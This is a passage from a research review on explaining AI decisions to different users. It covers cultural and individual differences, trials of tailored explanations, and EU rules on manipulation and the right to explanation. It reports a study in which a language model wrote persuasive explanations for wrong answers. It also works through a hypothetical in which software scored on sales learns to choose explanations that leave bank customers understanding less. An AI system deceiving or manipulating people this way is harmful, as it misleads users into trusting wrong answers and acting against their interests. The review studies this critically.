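| Effect | Original, Americans | Original, East Asians | Replication, WEIRD samples | Replication, less WEIRD samples |
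|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the opinions attributed to writers on each side | 2.47 | 0.74 | 1.81 | 1.84 |
| Increase in rule use when the question is about belonging | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

In the original sorting experiment, only the East Asians sorted differently depending on how the question was worded. In the replication, both the WEIRD and less WEIRD samples did, and the WEIRD samples changed more. The replication doesn't cleanly refute the original study, because Norenzayan and colleagues had predicted that Americans would use rules more than East Asians on each question, not that one group would be more sensitive to the wording. The less WEIRD samples also included people who weren't East Asian.

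Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* that the project had little chance of detecting cultural differences, but their own reanalysis didn't substantially change the project's conclusions.

Even if the original sorting result is right, it gives a bank little reason to show East Asian applicants similar past cases instead of a rule. An AI that approves or refuses a loan is deciding which group an applicant belongs to, and the Americans and East Asians gave almost identical answers when asked which group something belonged to.

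### Do explanations of people carry over to machines?

Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, apply the research on character and situation to AI. Some AI explanations use words for mental states, such as a message on the learning platform Wiski saying that Wiski "thinks" an exercise matches the learner's level. Feature-importance charts rarely use such words, but they also describe what happens inside the model. Peters and Carman call both kinds of explanation internalist and compare them with explaining a person's behaviour by beliefs or character.

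If people in some cultures prefer externalist explanations, which are based on roles, rules and circumstances, they may find internalist ones unsatisfying and trust them less. Peters and Carman therefore suggest externalist alternatives. For example, Wiski's message could be that the exercise had suited most other users at the same level, and a program that classifies shapes could refer to the task its makers gave it.

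This is a hypothesis about satisfaction and trust, and Peters and Carman acknowledge that they know of no test of it. It is also unclear which explanations count as internalist. A chart that attributes a refusal to a short credit history describes how the model works, but a reader could easily take the short history as a fact about the applicant's circumstances.

The two Wiski messages also differ in content, because only the second mentions evidence from other learners. If people in India preferred the second message, it might only be because they like evidence, which people in Germany might like too. A fair test would present the same facts in both styles, show both versions to people in at least two countries, and measure how well they could predict the system's next recommendation.

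Differences in how people explain behaviour don't always affect their later judgements. People in interdependent cultures, which emphasise ties and duties to others, tend to blame crimes on the offender's situation more than people in independent cultures do, which should make them more lenient. In *Not That Important Why You Did It*, Park, Vepachedu and colleagues note that studies across cultures contradict this prediction, and suggest that people in interdependent cultures give causes less weight when they judge offenders. Similarly, a loan applicant could prefer one style of AI explanation but draw the same conclusions from another.

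### Who took part in the studies

Peters and Carman also reviewed 206 studies, published between January 2012 and July 2022, that asked people about AI explanations. Only 107 gave the participants' country or region, which Peters and Carman used as a stand-in for culture. Of these, 87 (81.3%) sampled only Western populations, 9 only non-Western ones and 11 both. Participants came from the United States in 53 studies, the United Kingdom in 13 and Germany in 12.

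Seventy-five of the 107 studies (70.1%) drew conclusions that went beyond the population they had sampled, typically about what "users" or "people" do. This was not clearly more common in studies with only Western samples. By Peters and Carman's counts, 72% of those studies did it, compared with 64% of the mixed studies and 5 of the 9 non-Western ones.

The 70.1% figure depends on a strict rule under which a single broad sentence counted against an otherwise careful paper. Some of these researchers may have worded their results loosely without meaning that they held worldwide. But 193 of the 206 papers contained no sign that culture might limit their results, which is harder to explain by loose wording.

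Of the 34 earlier literature reviews that Peters and Carman checked, only two commented on the skew towards Western participants, and neither measured it. Mueller and colleagues' review for DARPA was one of two that mentioned cultural differences relevant to explanations. It mentioned a difference in preference for simple or complex explanations but didn't elaborate.

Results from a narrow sample may still hold elsewhere. Klein and colleagues tested 28 findings, and whether a sample was WEIRD clearly affected only three of them, including the one about sorting. But none of the 28 concerned AI explanations, so researchers still need to check whether results from American online workers hold in Lagos or Jakarta.

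### Community health workers in rural India

Chinasa Okolo and colleagues have done some of the few studies outside the West. Peters and Carman cite a 2022 review in which Okolo's team found only three papers on explainable AI that involved people in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Okolo's team also studied community health workers in rural India, who may increasingly have to use AI tools for diagnosis. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) summarises two of these studies. In the first, the workers knew little about AI but were fairly open to using it, and they often believed that its outputs could not be wrong. The second, *"If it is easy to understand then it will have value"* (2024), gave them an AI's diagnostic predictions with explanations, and many misread even simple visual explanations.

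The first study was mainly about attitudes and trust, while the misreadings in the second are evidence about understanding. They suggest that these workers may misread a standard chart. But they don't show that Indian culture caused the mistakes, since the workers' schooling and lack of experience with AI could also explain them. Kaur and colleagues found that even people with machine-learning experience often misread such charts.

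*ASHABot* (2024) describes a possible remedy in which health workers test their expectations of an AI against what it does. This reduced overreliance, which measures behaviour rather than understanding. The same tool might help beginners anywhere, so a designer could offer it to everyone.

### Recent comparisons between countries

According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), direct cross-cultural studies of what people want from AI are scarce, and most of the evidence concerns attitudes and trust. Cross-cultural comparisons of how well people understand AI explanations seem even rarer. One earlier study, listed in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024), compared the effects of explanations in highly automated vehicles across cultures. It looked at drivers' trust, preference and anxiety, which don't show whether they understood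 the car.

The closest recent experiment to a test of tailoring involved emails. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants edited AI drafts written in either a high-context style, which leaves more unsaid, or a more explicit low-context style. The researchers measured reliance by how much of each draft people kept, on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

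| Participants | High-context draft | Low-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.904 | 0.869 |
| American | 0.937 | 0.945 |

Each group kept slightly more of the draft in its own culture's style, but the difference was significant only for the Japanese participants. Americans kept so much of both drafts that a larger difference would have been hard to detect. If explanations worked the same way, people might accept them a little more readily when the style matched their culture. That would be a drawback whenever the AI was wrong. The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone would learn more.

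Two other recent studies measured trust but did not test explanations. In *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of chatbots in four countries, ratings were higher in Nigeria than in the other three, which included the United States and the United Kingdom. *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (2026) surveyed 202 computer science students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan, whose average trust was 3.11 out of 5. It attributes their caution to cultural attitudes to uncertainty and authority, and suggests that Western students may be less critical. But it had no Western comparison group, and Western students might be just as cautious.

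### What else differs between countries

People in different countries also differ in language, schooling and experience of AI, and any of these could produce what looks like a cultural difference. Suppose that people who have used AI a lot score 70% on a test of an explanation and others score 50%, whatever their country. If 80% of participants in one country and 30% in another are experienced, the national averages will be:

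First country: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66%

Second country: 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56%

The 10-point gap comes entirely from experience. People in the second country needed practice or some background on AI, but a designer who blamed culture might rewrite the explanation for them instead.

Trust in AI varies with experience and education. In *CompanionSim*, people who rated themselves as more expert in AI, or who adopted new technology more readily, gave chatbots higher ratings. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites research in which gender, age and education were strongly associated with attitudes to AI, while national culture mattered less.

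Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring cultural values directly instead of inferring them from nationality. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study that did this with a standard questionnaire and found that the values had no apparent effect on trust. It also cites research that attributed differences in trust between Black and white participants to their experiences of discrimination by institutions. An applicant whom banks have treated unfairly may doubt a bank's explanation for good reason, and changing its style won't remove that doubt.

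Language is particularly hard to separate from culture, because researchers usually test people in their own language and a translated explanation may be easier or harder to understand than the original. Testing bilingual people in both languages can help. In one sorting experiment, bilinguals from mainland China and Taiwan relied more on relationships between things when tested in Chinese than in English, while those from Hong Kong and Singapore sorted the same way in both. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (2025) describes research in which the same people switch between the thinking styles of different cultures. If a person's style depends on the situation, a system that chose explanations by nationality would sometimes choose the wrong one, even for users who fit the national pattern at other times.

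Differences between national averages are also a poor guide to individuals. Na and others, cited by Carstensen and colleagues, used 20 measures of social orientation and thinking style and found little evidence that people who scored high on one also scored high on the others. A person who explains behaviour by the situation may therefore still group things by rules rather than by resemblance.

The children in Carstensen and colleagues' study also described pictures from memory. Earlier researchers had found that East Asians paid more attention to the background on this task. American children mentioned the main object first in 86% of their descriptions, and Chinese children in 81%. The difference was statistically significant, but a designer who assumed that Chinese children start with the background would be wrong about four times in five.

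## Trials of tailored explanations

Group averages may be a poor guide to individuals, but researchers can test tailoring directly by giving different people different explanations and measuring what they learn. A fair trial would randomly assign each person to one of three versions:

- a matched version that should suit that person
- a mismatched version that should suit the opposite kind of person
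- a common version, which is the best single explanation for everyone.

Afterwards, everyone would take the same test of actual understanding.

A trial of tailored explanations could mislead if it doesn't also test giving everyone the same version. In one of the invented loan experiments, novices predicted 55% of the system's decisions with a short list of reasons and 57% with a full chart, while experts predicted 70% and 85%. Giving novices the list and experts the chart would produce an average of 70%, compared with 63.5% if the versions were swapped. Tailoring would look like a success in that comparison, but giving everyone the chart would produce 71%.

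Such a trial would also have to be large. If test scores varied as much as in the comment-moderation experiment, researchers would need about 200 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain.

### Opening the explanation for students who would skip it

Conati's group tested a tailored design in their tutoring system. Their earlier work suggested that less conscientious students learned more with explanations, and that students low in need for cognition paid less attention to them. For *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, they kept the content of the explanations the same but changed how the system delivered them to students low in both traits. The first page now opened automatically beside each hint, whereas before students had to click a button to see it. If students tried to close the explanations within 27 seconds, they saw a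 message that gave reasons to keep reading and asked whether they still wanted to leave.

The researchers recruited 39 students who scored low on both traits. Of these, 23 used the new design and 16 the original, but the researchers excluded three of the 23 from the analysis because they never received a hint. Students with the new design looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for those with the original. The box probably contributed little, since seven of the ten students who saw it closed the explanations anyway.

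Students with the new design closed 70% of the gap between their first test score and full marks, compared with 20% for those with the original. This difference is suspiciously large. If the gains roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen student with the new design would improve more than a randomly chosen student with the original about 98 times in 100. Part of the reason is that students with the original design did badly. In the research team's earlier study, students who had no explanations closed 45% of the gap.

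It isn't clear that reading the explanations caused the improvement. Attention to them correlated with learning (0.5) across the two groups combined, but the groups differed in both attention and learning, which would produce a correlation anyway. The two students with the original design who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little. The researchers also don't report assigning students to the designs at random.

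Even if the new design caused the whole gain, the trial wouldn't show that the design should depend on students' personality. No students high in either trait took part, and opening the first page automatically might help those students too. The test also covered the algorithm the students were studying, not the AI that chose the hints. Students with the new design were more likely to agree that they understood the hints, but nobody tested whether they did.

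According to the same paper, Hostetter and colleagues improved students' learning of probability with one-sentence explanations tailored to whether a student cared more about learning or efficiency.

### Explanations that answer a likely mistake

Designers can also tailor an explanation to the mistake a person is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed all the reasons pilates would suit her. In a contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

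The software produced these contrasts in four steps:

1. A model trained on an expert's choices picked an exercise.
2. A model trained on laypeople's choices predicted the wrong answer that people were most likely to give.
3. The software compared the two exercises on each point, such as flexibility or a preference for exercising indoors.
4. A language model turned the differences into sentences.

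The third step uses a simple calculation for each point:

Difference = expert's weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the predicted choice)

Suppose the expert's weights are 2 for flexibility and 1 for muscle. If pilates scores 1 for flexibility and 0 for muscle, and resistance training scores the reverse, the weighted differences are +2 and −1. The explanation therefore gives flexibility as the reason to choose pilates and muscle as a drawback. Natalie can do either exercise indoors, so the difference on that factor is zero and the explanation omits it.

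The analysis covered 628 people. Each made five decisions alone, then 14 with or without AI help, then five more alone. The AI was right in about 71% of cases. The table shows accuracy in the last five decisions, adjusted for how well people did in the first five.

| Help during the 14 decisions | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
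| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% |

The eight-point advantage of the predicted contrast over ordinary explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.02). People given ordinary explanations did not clearly do better than people with no AI. Comparisons with the no-AI group are less reliable, because the researchers excluded people who performed near chance from the groups with AI help but not from the no-AI group.

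This is good evidence that the content of an explanation affects what people learn about a task, at least in the short term. But it doesn't show that the content should differ between people, because the software used one model of the average layperson for everyone. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a model of each individual might work better. The closest thing to this was explaining the AI's advice in relation to each person's own first answer, and people who got these explanations learned no more than those who saw the predicted answer. However, they saw the AI's advice only after deciding and felt less competent as a result, which could have hidden a benefit.

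Contrastive explanations didn't reduce overreliance. People followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions with either the predicted contrast or an ordinary explanation.

Need for cognition made no detectable difference to how well contrastive explanations worked. Actively open-minded thinking, a readiness to weigh new evidence against one's own beliefs, seemed to matter more. After seeing the predicted contrast, people who scored high on this trait got 52% right and people who scored low got 42%. But both groups saw the same kind of explanation, so this difference doesn't show that the trait changed how well the explanations worked.

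### Putting each person's priorities first

*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku, 2026) is the trial closest to a fair test of tailoring. It compared matched, mismatched and common versions, though these differed only in the order of their sentences. The 122 participants first wrote about four offers, such as a mobile phone plan and a home-cleaning service. Software estimated how much each person's writing emphasised six kinds of information, including price, travel and availability. It then arranged six sentences about a new recommendation, such as a concert, starting with the kinds of information that the person usually emphasised. It sometimes also placed two sentences together because the person tended to mention those topics together.

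Every participant read about four outings, with the sentences ordered by a different method for each. The text then disappeared, and participants answered two questions about it.

| How the software ordered the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| By the person's own profile | 86.5% |
| By another participant's profile | 66.0% |
| By the average profile of the other participants | 63.9% |
| By a language model that had the person's profile | 73.0% |

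A gain of about 20 points from sentence order alone is extraordinarily large, so other researchers should try to reproduce it. The common version may also have been easy to beat, because it followed an average of other people's priorities, whereas a good writer would suit the order to the outing. For one of the four outings, the language model's order did slightly better than the person's own profile (78.3% against 73.4%).

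The questions tested what people understood and remembered about the outings, not whether they understood why a system had recommended them. Munduku's profiles also don't include age, personality or culture. The profiles might be practical for a chatbot that already has a lot of a user's writing, but a bank would have to ask its loan applicants for writing samples.

### A driving assistant that changes format

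A system can also use a person's mistakes to learn which explanation format suits them. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, had people direct a simulated car through a city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants could recognise these because the explanation gave an irrelevant reason, such as the weather.

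In a first study with 30 people, participants liked sentences best and followed less wrong advice with them than with pictures. People who preferred a particular format did not reliably do best with it. Silva and colleagues therefore built an assistant that recorded which formats each person disliked and which led to wrong turns. It chose between formats using a weighted average:

Chance of a format = λ × chance based on preference + (1 − λ) × chance based on performance

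The weight λ is high when the assistant predicts that the driver will turn the correct way and low when it predicts a mistake. Suppose the chance of a picture is 60% based on the driver's preferences but 20% based on the driver's record with pictures. The combined chance is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56% when λ is 0.9, and 24% when λ is 0.1.

In a second study, 60 people each used this assistant and one alternative. They followed wrong advice less often with it than with an assistant that chose formats at random or one that considered only their preferences. But it was not clearly better than an assistant that gave everyone sentences. If the researchers divided people equally, only 15 made that comparison, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Silva and colleagues think their method would be most useful when nobody knows the best format in advance. A designer could also find the best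 format by testing all three on a small group, as the researchers did in the first study.

### Language models that rewrite explanations

Language models make it easy to rewrite an explanation for each reader, but researchers have mostly measured what readers think of the rewritten versions. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes a system that supplements SHAP charts with text tailored to the reader's background. In a small survey with interviews, laypeople found this text more helpful than generic text, while experts noticed little difference.

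*Mind the Prompt* (2026) used a language model to adapt explanations of an AI's plans to readers with different expertise. Ratings of understanding tended to rise. In one case study, readers correctly identified the intended audience about half the time, well above chance. The model can evidently write for different audiences, but identifying the audience doesn't show that readers learned from the explanations.

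*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports which explanations students preferred and whether, in a simulation, acting on them improved students' performance. Real students might misunderstand the advice or not follow it. None of these three projects tested readers' actual understanding or tailored explanations to their age.

Explanations that help people learn don't always satisfy them, as Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty point out. In the exercise experiment, how much people learned didn't correlate with how competent they felt.

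Trials should also test whether tailored text works better than good generic text. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, everyone saw the same text beside each chart, and perceived understanding still rose by 0.35 points out of five and trust by 0.26. Some of the increase in trust may come from persuasion. For example, the text about faulty circuit boards mentioned that similar charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how it works.

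Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention check, but their perceived understanding rose by 0.38 points, similar to the gain in the full group. An earlier round with 63 other people and an older language model produced a gain of 0.43 points, so newer models don't obviously write more helpful explanations.

### Designs that need no profile

Plain wording is the simplest alternative to tailoring. Besides the results from the driving simulator, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports that people found plain-language explanations of an AI that detects fake reviews easy to follow, though this was their opinion rather than a test result.

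Another option is to show the main reason briefly and offer more detail on request, but many people won't ask for it. In the tutoring trial, nine of the 16 students who used the original design never opened the explanations. Three hadn't noticed the button, four saw no need for an explanation, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. The main reason should therefore be visible from the start, with only the detail behind a button.

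A conversation lets people ask about whatever confuses them. Mathur and Desai imagine a student, Kimi, who gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same explanation each time. A human tutor would notice that she was misreading the problem and try another approach. An AI tutor could do the same by responding to her answers, without knowing anything about her personality.

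So far, conversation hasn't clearly helped people understand AI systems better. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a deliberately flawed model that predicted bicycle rentals, with charts showing how it worked. Some could question an AI assistant about the charts, while others had a fixed list of written questions and answers. In a later test without these aids, the assistant group got 50% of the questions about the model right and the other group got 47%, where guessing would give 20%. The groups were also about equally good at identifying where the model went wrong. These results are preliminary and the sample was small, so by a rough calculation the assistant's true effect on understanding could be anywhere from a 9-point drop to a 15-point gain.

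*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 306 people judged loan applications with an AI's help. The experiment compared a dashboard offering several kinds of explanation with a conversational version. The conversational version brought limited improvements in understanding and trust. People relied too much on the AI with either version, and more so when a language model powered the conversation.

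If users choose their own explanation format, the system doesn't need a profile of them, but they may choose badly. In the driving simulator, people gave more positive feedback during the task to the assistant that followed their preferences, yet they accepted more of its wrong advice. A bank could let customers switch between a chart and a sentence, but it should first check how well they understand each one.

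### What designers can do for each group

Most advice that the evidence supports applies to everyone, even when it comes from research on one group. The table lists the main options and how well researchers have tested them.

| Characteristic | Reasonable design choice | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with AI | Put a short guide beside each chart and let regular users hide it | Ratings of understanding improved, but nobody tested actual understanding |
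| Knowledge of the subject | Give newcomers more background and reduce it as they gain experience | Strong in classrooms, but mostly indirect for AI explanations |
| Age | Remove time limits, keep text on the screen and state in words how features combine | Mostly from experiments without AI |
| Working memory | Keep rules and similar past cases visible | Hiding a decision tree reduced accuracy, but nobody measured memory |
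| Reading ability | Shorten the text and try adding pictures | Weak readers found long explanations confusing, but nobody has tested a shorter version on them |
| Need for cognition and conscientiousness | Show the main reason automatically | One small trial, with low scorers only |
| Other personality traits | Make no special version | Effects are inconsistent and mostly concern ratings |
| Culture | Check that people understand each translation | Almost no comparisons of actual understanding |
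| Mental health | Tell people how many of the AI's decisions they predicted correctly | An inference from research without AI explanations |

Designers can often respond to what people do without identifying their traits. Conati and colleagues suggest that a system should offer explanations to people low in need for cognition if they don't open them. The system could make the same offer to anyone who hasn't opened one, which would be easier than detecting the trait. In preliminary work, researchers could infer need for cognition from eye movements with 67% accuracy, but only after seeing most of the session.

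Differences in subject knowledge are the best reason to give people different versions of an explanation. If a bank cuts the background from its explanations as loan officers gain experience, it should still show every officer the reasons for each decision. Before adopting the shorter version, the bank could randomly assign some officers to keep the full one and test whether both groups predict the AI's decisions equally well.

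## Who is most easily misled by an explanation, and what the law protects

The researchers in these trials wanted their explanations to help people. But a company or an attacker could use an explanation to make people trust a wrong answer, and some people may be easier to mislead than others.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had 205 people from an American university and an online labour market read 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. A language model wrote the explanations to support whichever answer the researchers supplied. Participants rated their trust from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely) and gave a reason for each rating, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

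People named the explanation as their reason about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, their trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These two figures probably overstate how easily people were misled. People who knew an answer was wrong would often have given their own knowledge as the reason for their rating, so the figures mostly cover people who couldn't tell. When people relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, wrong answers still scored only about 0.37 points lower than right ones.

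On easy questions, people trusted right answers more than wrong ones (an average of 4.98 against 3.69), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more (4.73 against 4.53). The explanations that kept the most trust generally sounded like sober expert advice, while those that used flattery or emotional appeals tended to keep less.

### Who was misled most

Fan and colleagues conclude that younger people, people with less formal education and people who already trusted AI were the most vulnerable. The table shows their results by age.

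| Age | People | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 84 | 4.63 | 4.49 | 0.14 |
| 25–34 | 39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 0.51 |
| 35–44 | 30 | 4.57 | 4.09 | 0.48 |
| 45–54 | 25 | 5.09 | 4.49 | 0.60 |
| 55–64 | 22 | 5.32 | 4.75 | 0.57 |
| 65 or older | 5 | 4.94 | 3.87 | 1.07 |

The youngest group was worst at telling right answers from wrong ones, but people aged 55 to 64 trusted wrong answers the most, so which group was misled most depends on the measure. The large difference among people over 65 comes from only five people, so one or two unusual participants could account for much of it. Fan and colleagues also analysed the ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are.

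Older participants relied more on their own knowledge, which may have helped them spot mistakes. This is consistent with older people's lower test scores in the comment-moderation experiment, because someone can understand an AI poorly and still recognise a wrong answer on a familiar subject.

The comparison between education levels also depends on the measure. The difference in trust between right and wrong answers was 0.26 points among people with only a high school diploma and 0.56 among people with a bachelor's degree. Yet the two groups trusted wrong answers almost equally (4.37 and 4.38). The college graduates mainly trusted right answers more, so those with less education seem to have missed out on good advice rather than fallen for more bad advice.

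The effects of age and education may also partly overlap. The group with some college education or a two-year degree had the smallest difference of any group, at 0.19 points, and undergraduates would belong to both that group and the youngest one. The researchers analysed each characteristic separately, so they can't tell which of the two mattered.

People who somewhat trusted AI before the experiment rated wrong answers 4.80, compared with 3.86 among people who somewhat distrusted it. But distrustful people also rated right answers lower, as general sceptics would. The roughly five people who strongly trusted AI had the largest gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers, at 1.17 points. Fan and colleagues consider this group vulnerable because it still trusted wrong answers a fair amount, yet they consider older people less vulnerable because their ratings of right and wrong answers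 differed a lot.

People who said they knew AI well were not visibly protected from being misled. The difference was 0.35 points among those who called themselves very familiar with AI and 0.66 points among the 15 or so who called themselves only slightly familiar.

All these figures measure self-reported trust. Participants didn't choose an answer themselves or lose anything by trusting a bad one, so the experiment doesn't measure overreliance. Someone might rate an explanation 5 out of 7 and still look the answer up before acting on it. Participants also never saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of their trust came from the explanation rather than from the answer already looking plausible.

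### The same profile can teach or persuade

Fan and colleagues suggest that an AI system could predict how vulnerable a user is and adapt its explanations, for instance by emphasizing its uncertainty more. They haven't tested this. A company that could make such predictions would know which users to warn, but also which were least likely to notice a missing warning.

A company could mislead people without intending to, because software that chooses explanations learns to maximise whatever score the company gives it. Suppose a bank's AI recommends payment insurance to borrowers. Among customers with a certain profile, 70% can correctly say what the insurance covers after reading version A of the explanation, and 40% buy the insurance. After version B, only 50% can say what it covers, but 60% buy it. The software will show these customers version A if the score measures understanding, and version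 B if it measures sales. Scoring the software on trust could have a similar effect to scoring it on sales.

Nobody yet knows how much a profile of someone would help to persuade them. Fan and colleagues assigned explanations at random rather than fitting them to the person. The known effects of personality are weak and inconsistent. They mostly concern trust and persuasion, so a personality profile currently looks more useful for persuading people than for teaching them.

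Some safeguards don't need a profile of the user. Fan and colleagues propose checking every figure and citation in an explanation against a reliable source, and labelling or blocking those that fail. They haven't tested this either, but it would protect people regardless of their age or how readily they trust an explanation.

### Guessing age or mental health from behaviour

Many of these profiles would have to come from behaviour, such as how quickly people type, what they click on or how they phrase a question. A bank already has a loan applicant's date of birth, but it has no need to know whether she is depressed. If its software guesses that she is, the bank holds information she never chose to share and may not know exists. The guess could also reach the people or models that decide on her loan.

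The guess will often be wrong, too. Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 customers have severe symptoms of depression. Software that recognises 80% of them, and correctly clears 80% of everyone else, will flag 80 people with severe symptoms and 180 without. Only 31% of the people it flags will have severe symptoms, and the other 69% will get an explanation meant for people who do.

Even a correct guess can lead to stereotyping. A 70-year-old customer doesn't necessarily have a poor memory or dislike numbers, and a simplified explanation might leave out the figure he needs to challenge a decision. He may never learn that other customers saw more. He could undo a setting he chose himself, but he can't correct the mistake if the bank shortens his explanation because it inferred his age.

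### The cost of treating everyone the same

Giving everyone the same explanation also disadvantages some people. A designer who writes only one version will probably write it for people with a similar education, and weaker readers may find it confusing, as they did in the tutoring study. If someone can't use the bank's only explanation, it helps them little that everyone else received the same one. Changes meant to help everyone can also widen the gap between people, as Buçinca and colleagues worried when they made people pause before seeing an AI's advice.

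This is a good reason to adapt explanations, but it doesn't justify guessing people's characteristics. A bank can offer a shorter text, a spoken version or help from staff to anyone who wants it. It can also ask applicants what would have changed the decision, and explain again to those who get it wrong.

Records of customers' misunderstandings are still sensitive, because a salesperson could use them to find customers who don't check the details. The bank would need to keep these records away from its sales and lending teams and delete them when they were no longer useful.

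### The ban on exploiting vulnerable people

The EU's AI Act bans some of the worst uses of such profiles. Article 5(1)(b), quoted in Oxford University Press (2024), prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" if they have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Because the rule covers effects as well as aims, a company could break it without meaning to. Holla's *The AI Act explained*, a guide from a Dutch law firm, gives the example of offering older people more expensive insurance because of their reduced cognitive abilities.

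The ban could therefore apply to a lender whose AI used misleading explanations to sell ruinous loans to older customers. It probably wouldn't apply if the explanations only confused those customers. Serious mental illness may count as a disability, but the list doesn't include personality, education or a trusting attitude to AI. A proposed amendment would have added "known or predicted personality traits", but the final text leaves them out.

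A second ban protects people whether or not they belong to a vulnerable group. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that influence behaviour and do significant harm. Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. The Forum reports that a year after they took effect, no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions.

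Galli and Novelli argue that the Act mostly treats vulnerability as a trait of certain people, whereas everyone who deals with an AI is vulnerable to a degree that depends on its design. They suggest reading "specific social situation" broadly enough to cover this. Fan and colleagues' results give their argument some support, since trust in wrong answers was about one point higher on hard questions than on easy ones, a larger gap than the one between any two age groups.

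### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when:

- an organisation bases its decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness
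- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The starting date of the right in Article 86 is not entirely clear. The AI Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so on paper the right already applies.

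But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it is uncertain whether a loan applicant could rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption could let a bank keep using an old model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

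The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a similar right for some automated decisions. An opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because the older one takes precedence.

### Health data

The GDPR treats information about physical or mental health as a special category of data. Organisations may not process it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This rule would probably cover software that labels a customer as depressed, even from typing speed alone. A loan applicant's consent may not be valid, because consent must be freely given and she might fear that refusing would count against her. Age and personality are not special categories, but the GDPR's ordinary rules on personal data still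 cover them.

The AI Act leaves this protection largely in place. Data protection law applies alongside the Act, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Omnibus allows more organisations to process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but this exception does not permit them to choose explanations according to someone's mental health.

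### What the law doesn't require

None of these provisions requires an organisation to check whether people understand its explanations. Article 86 does not specify how to judge whether an explanation is clear, or who must find it clear. The bans concern harmful manipulation. The GDPR's rules on health data limit what an organisation may know about its customers, but do not govern how well it must explain things to them.

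The AI Act's duty to promote AI literacy doesn't fill this gap, because it covers an organisation's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, not its customers. The Omnibus also weakened the duty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), organisations must now support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual.

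This matters because people often need an explanation to use their other rights. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry, gives claiming compensation and taking legal action as examples. An applicant who misreads the bank's reason for refusing her may contest the wrong point or not contest the decision at all. These provisions would not require the bank to check whether she had understood.
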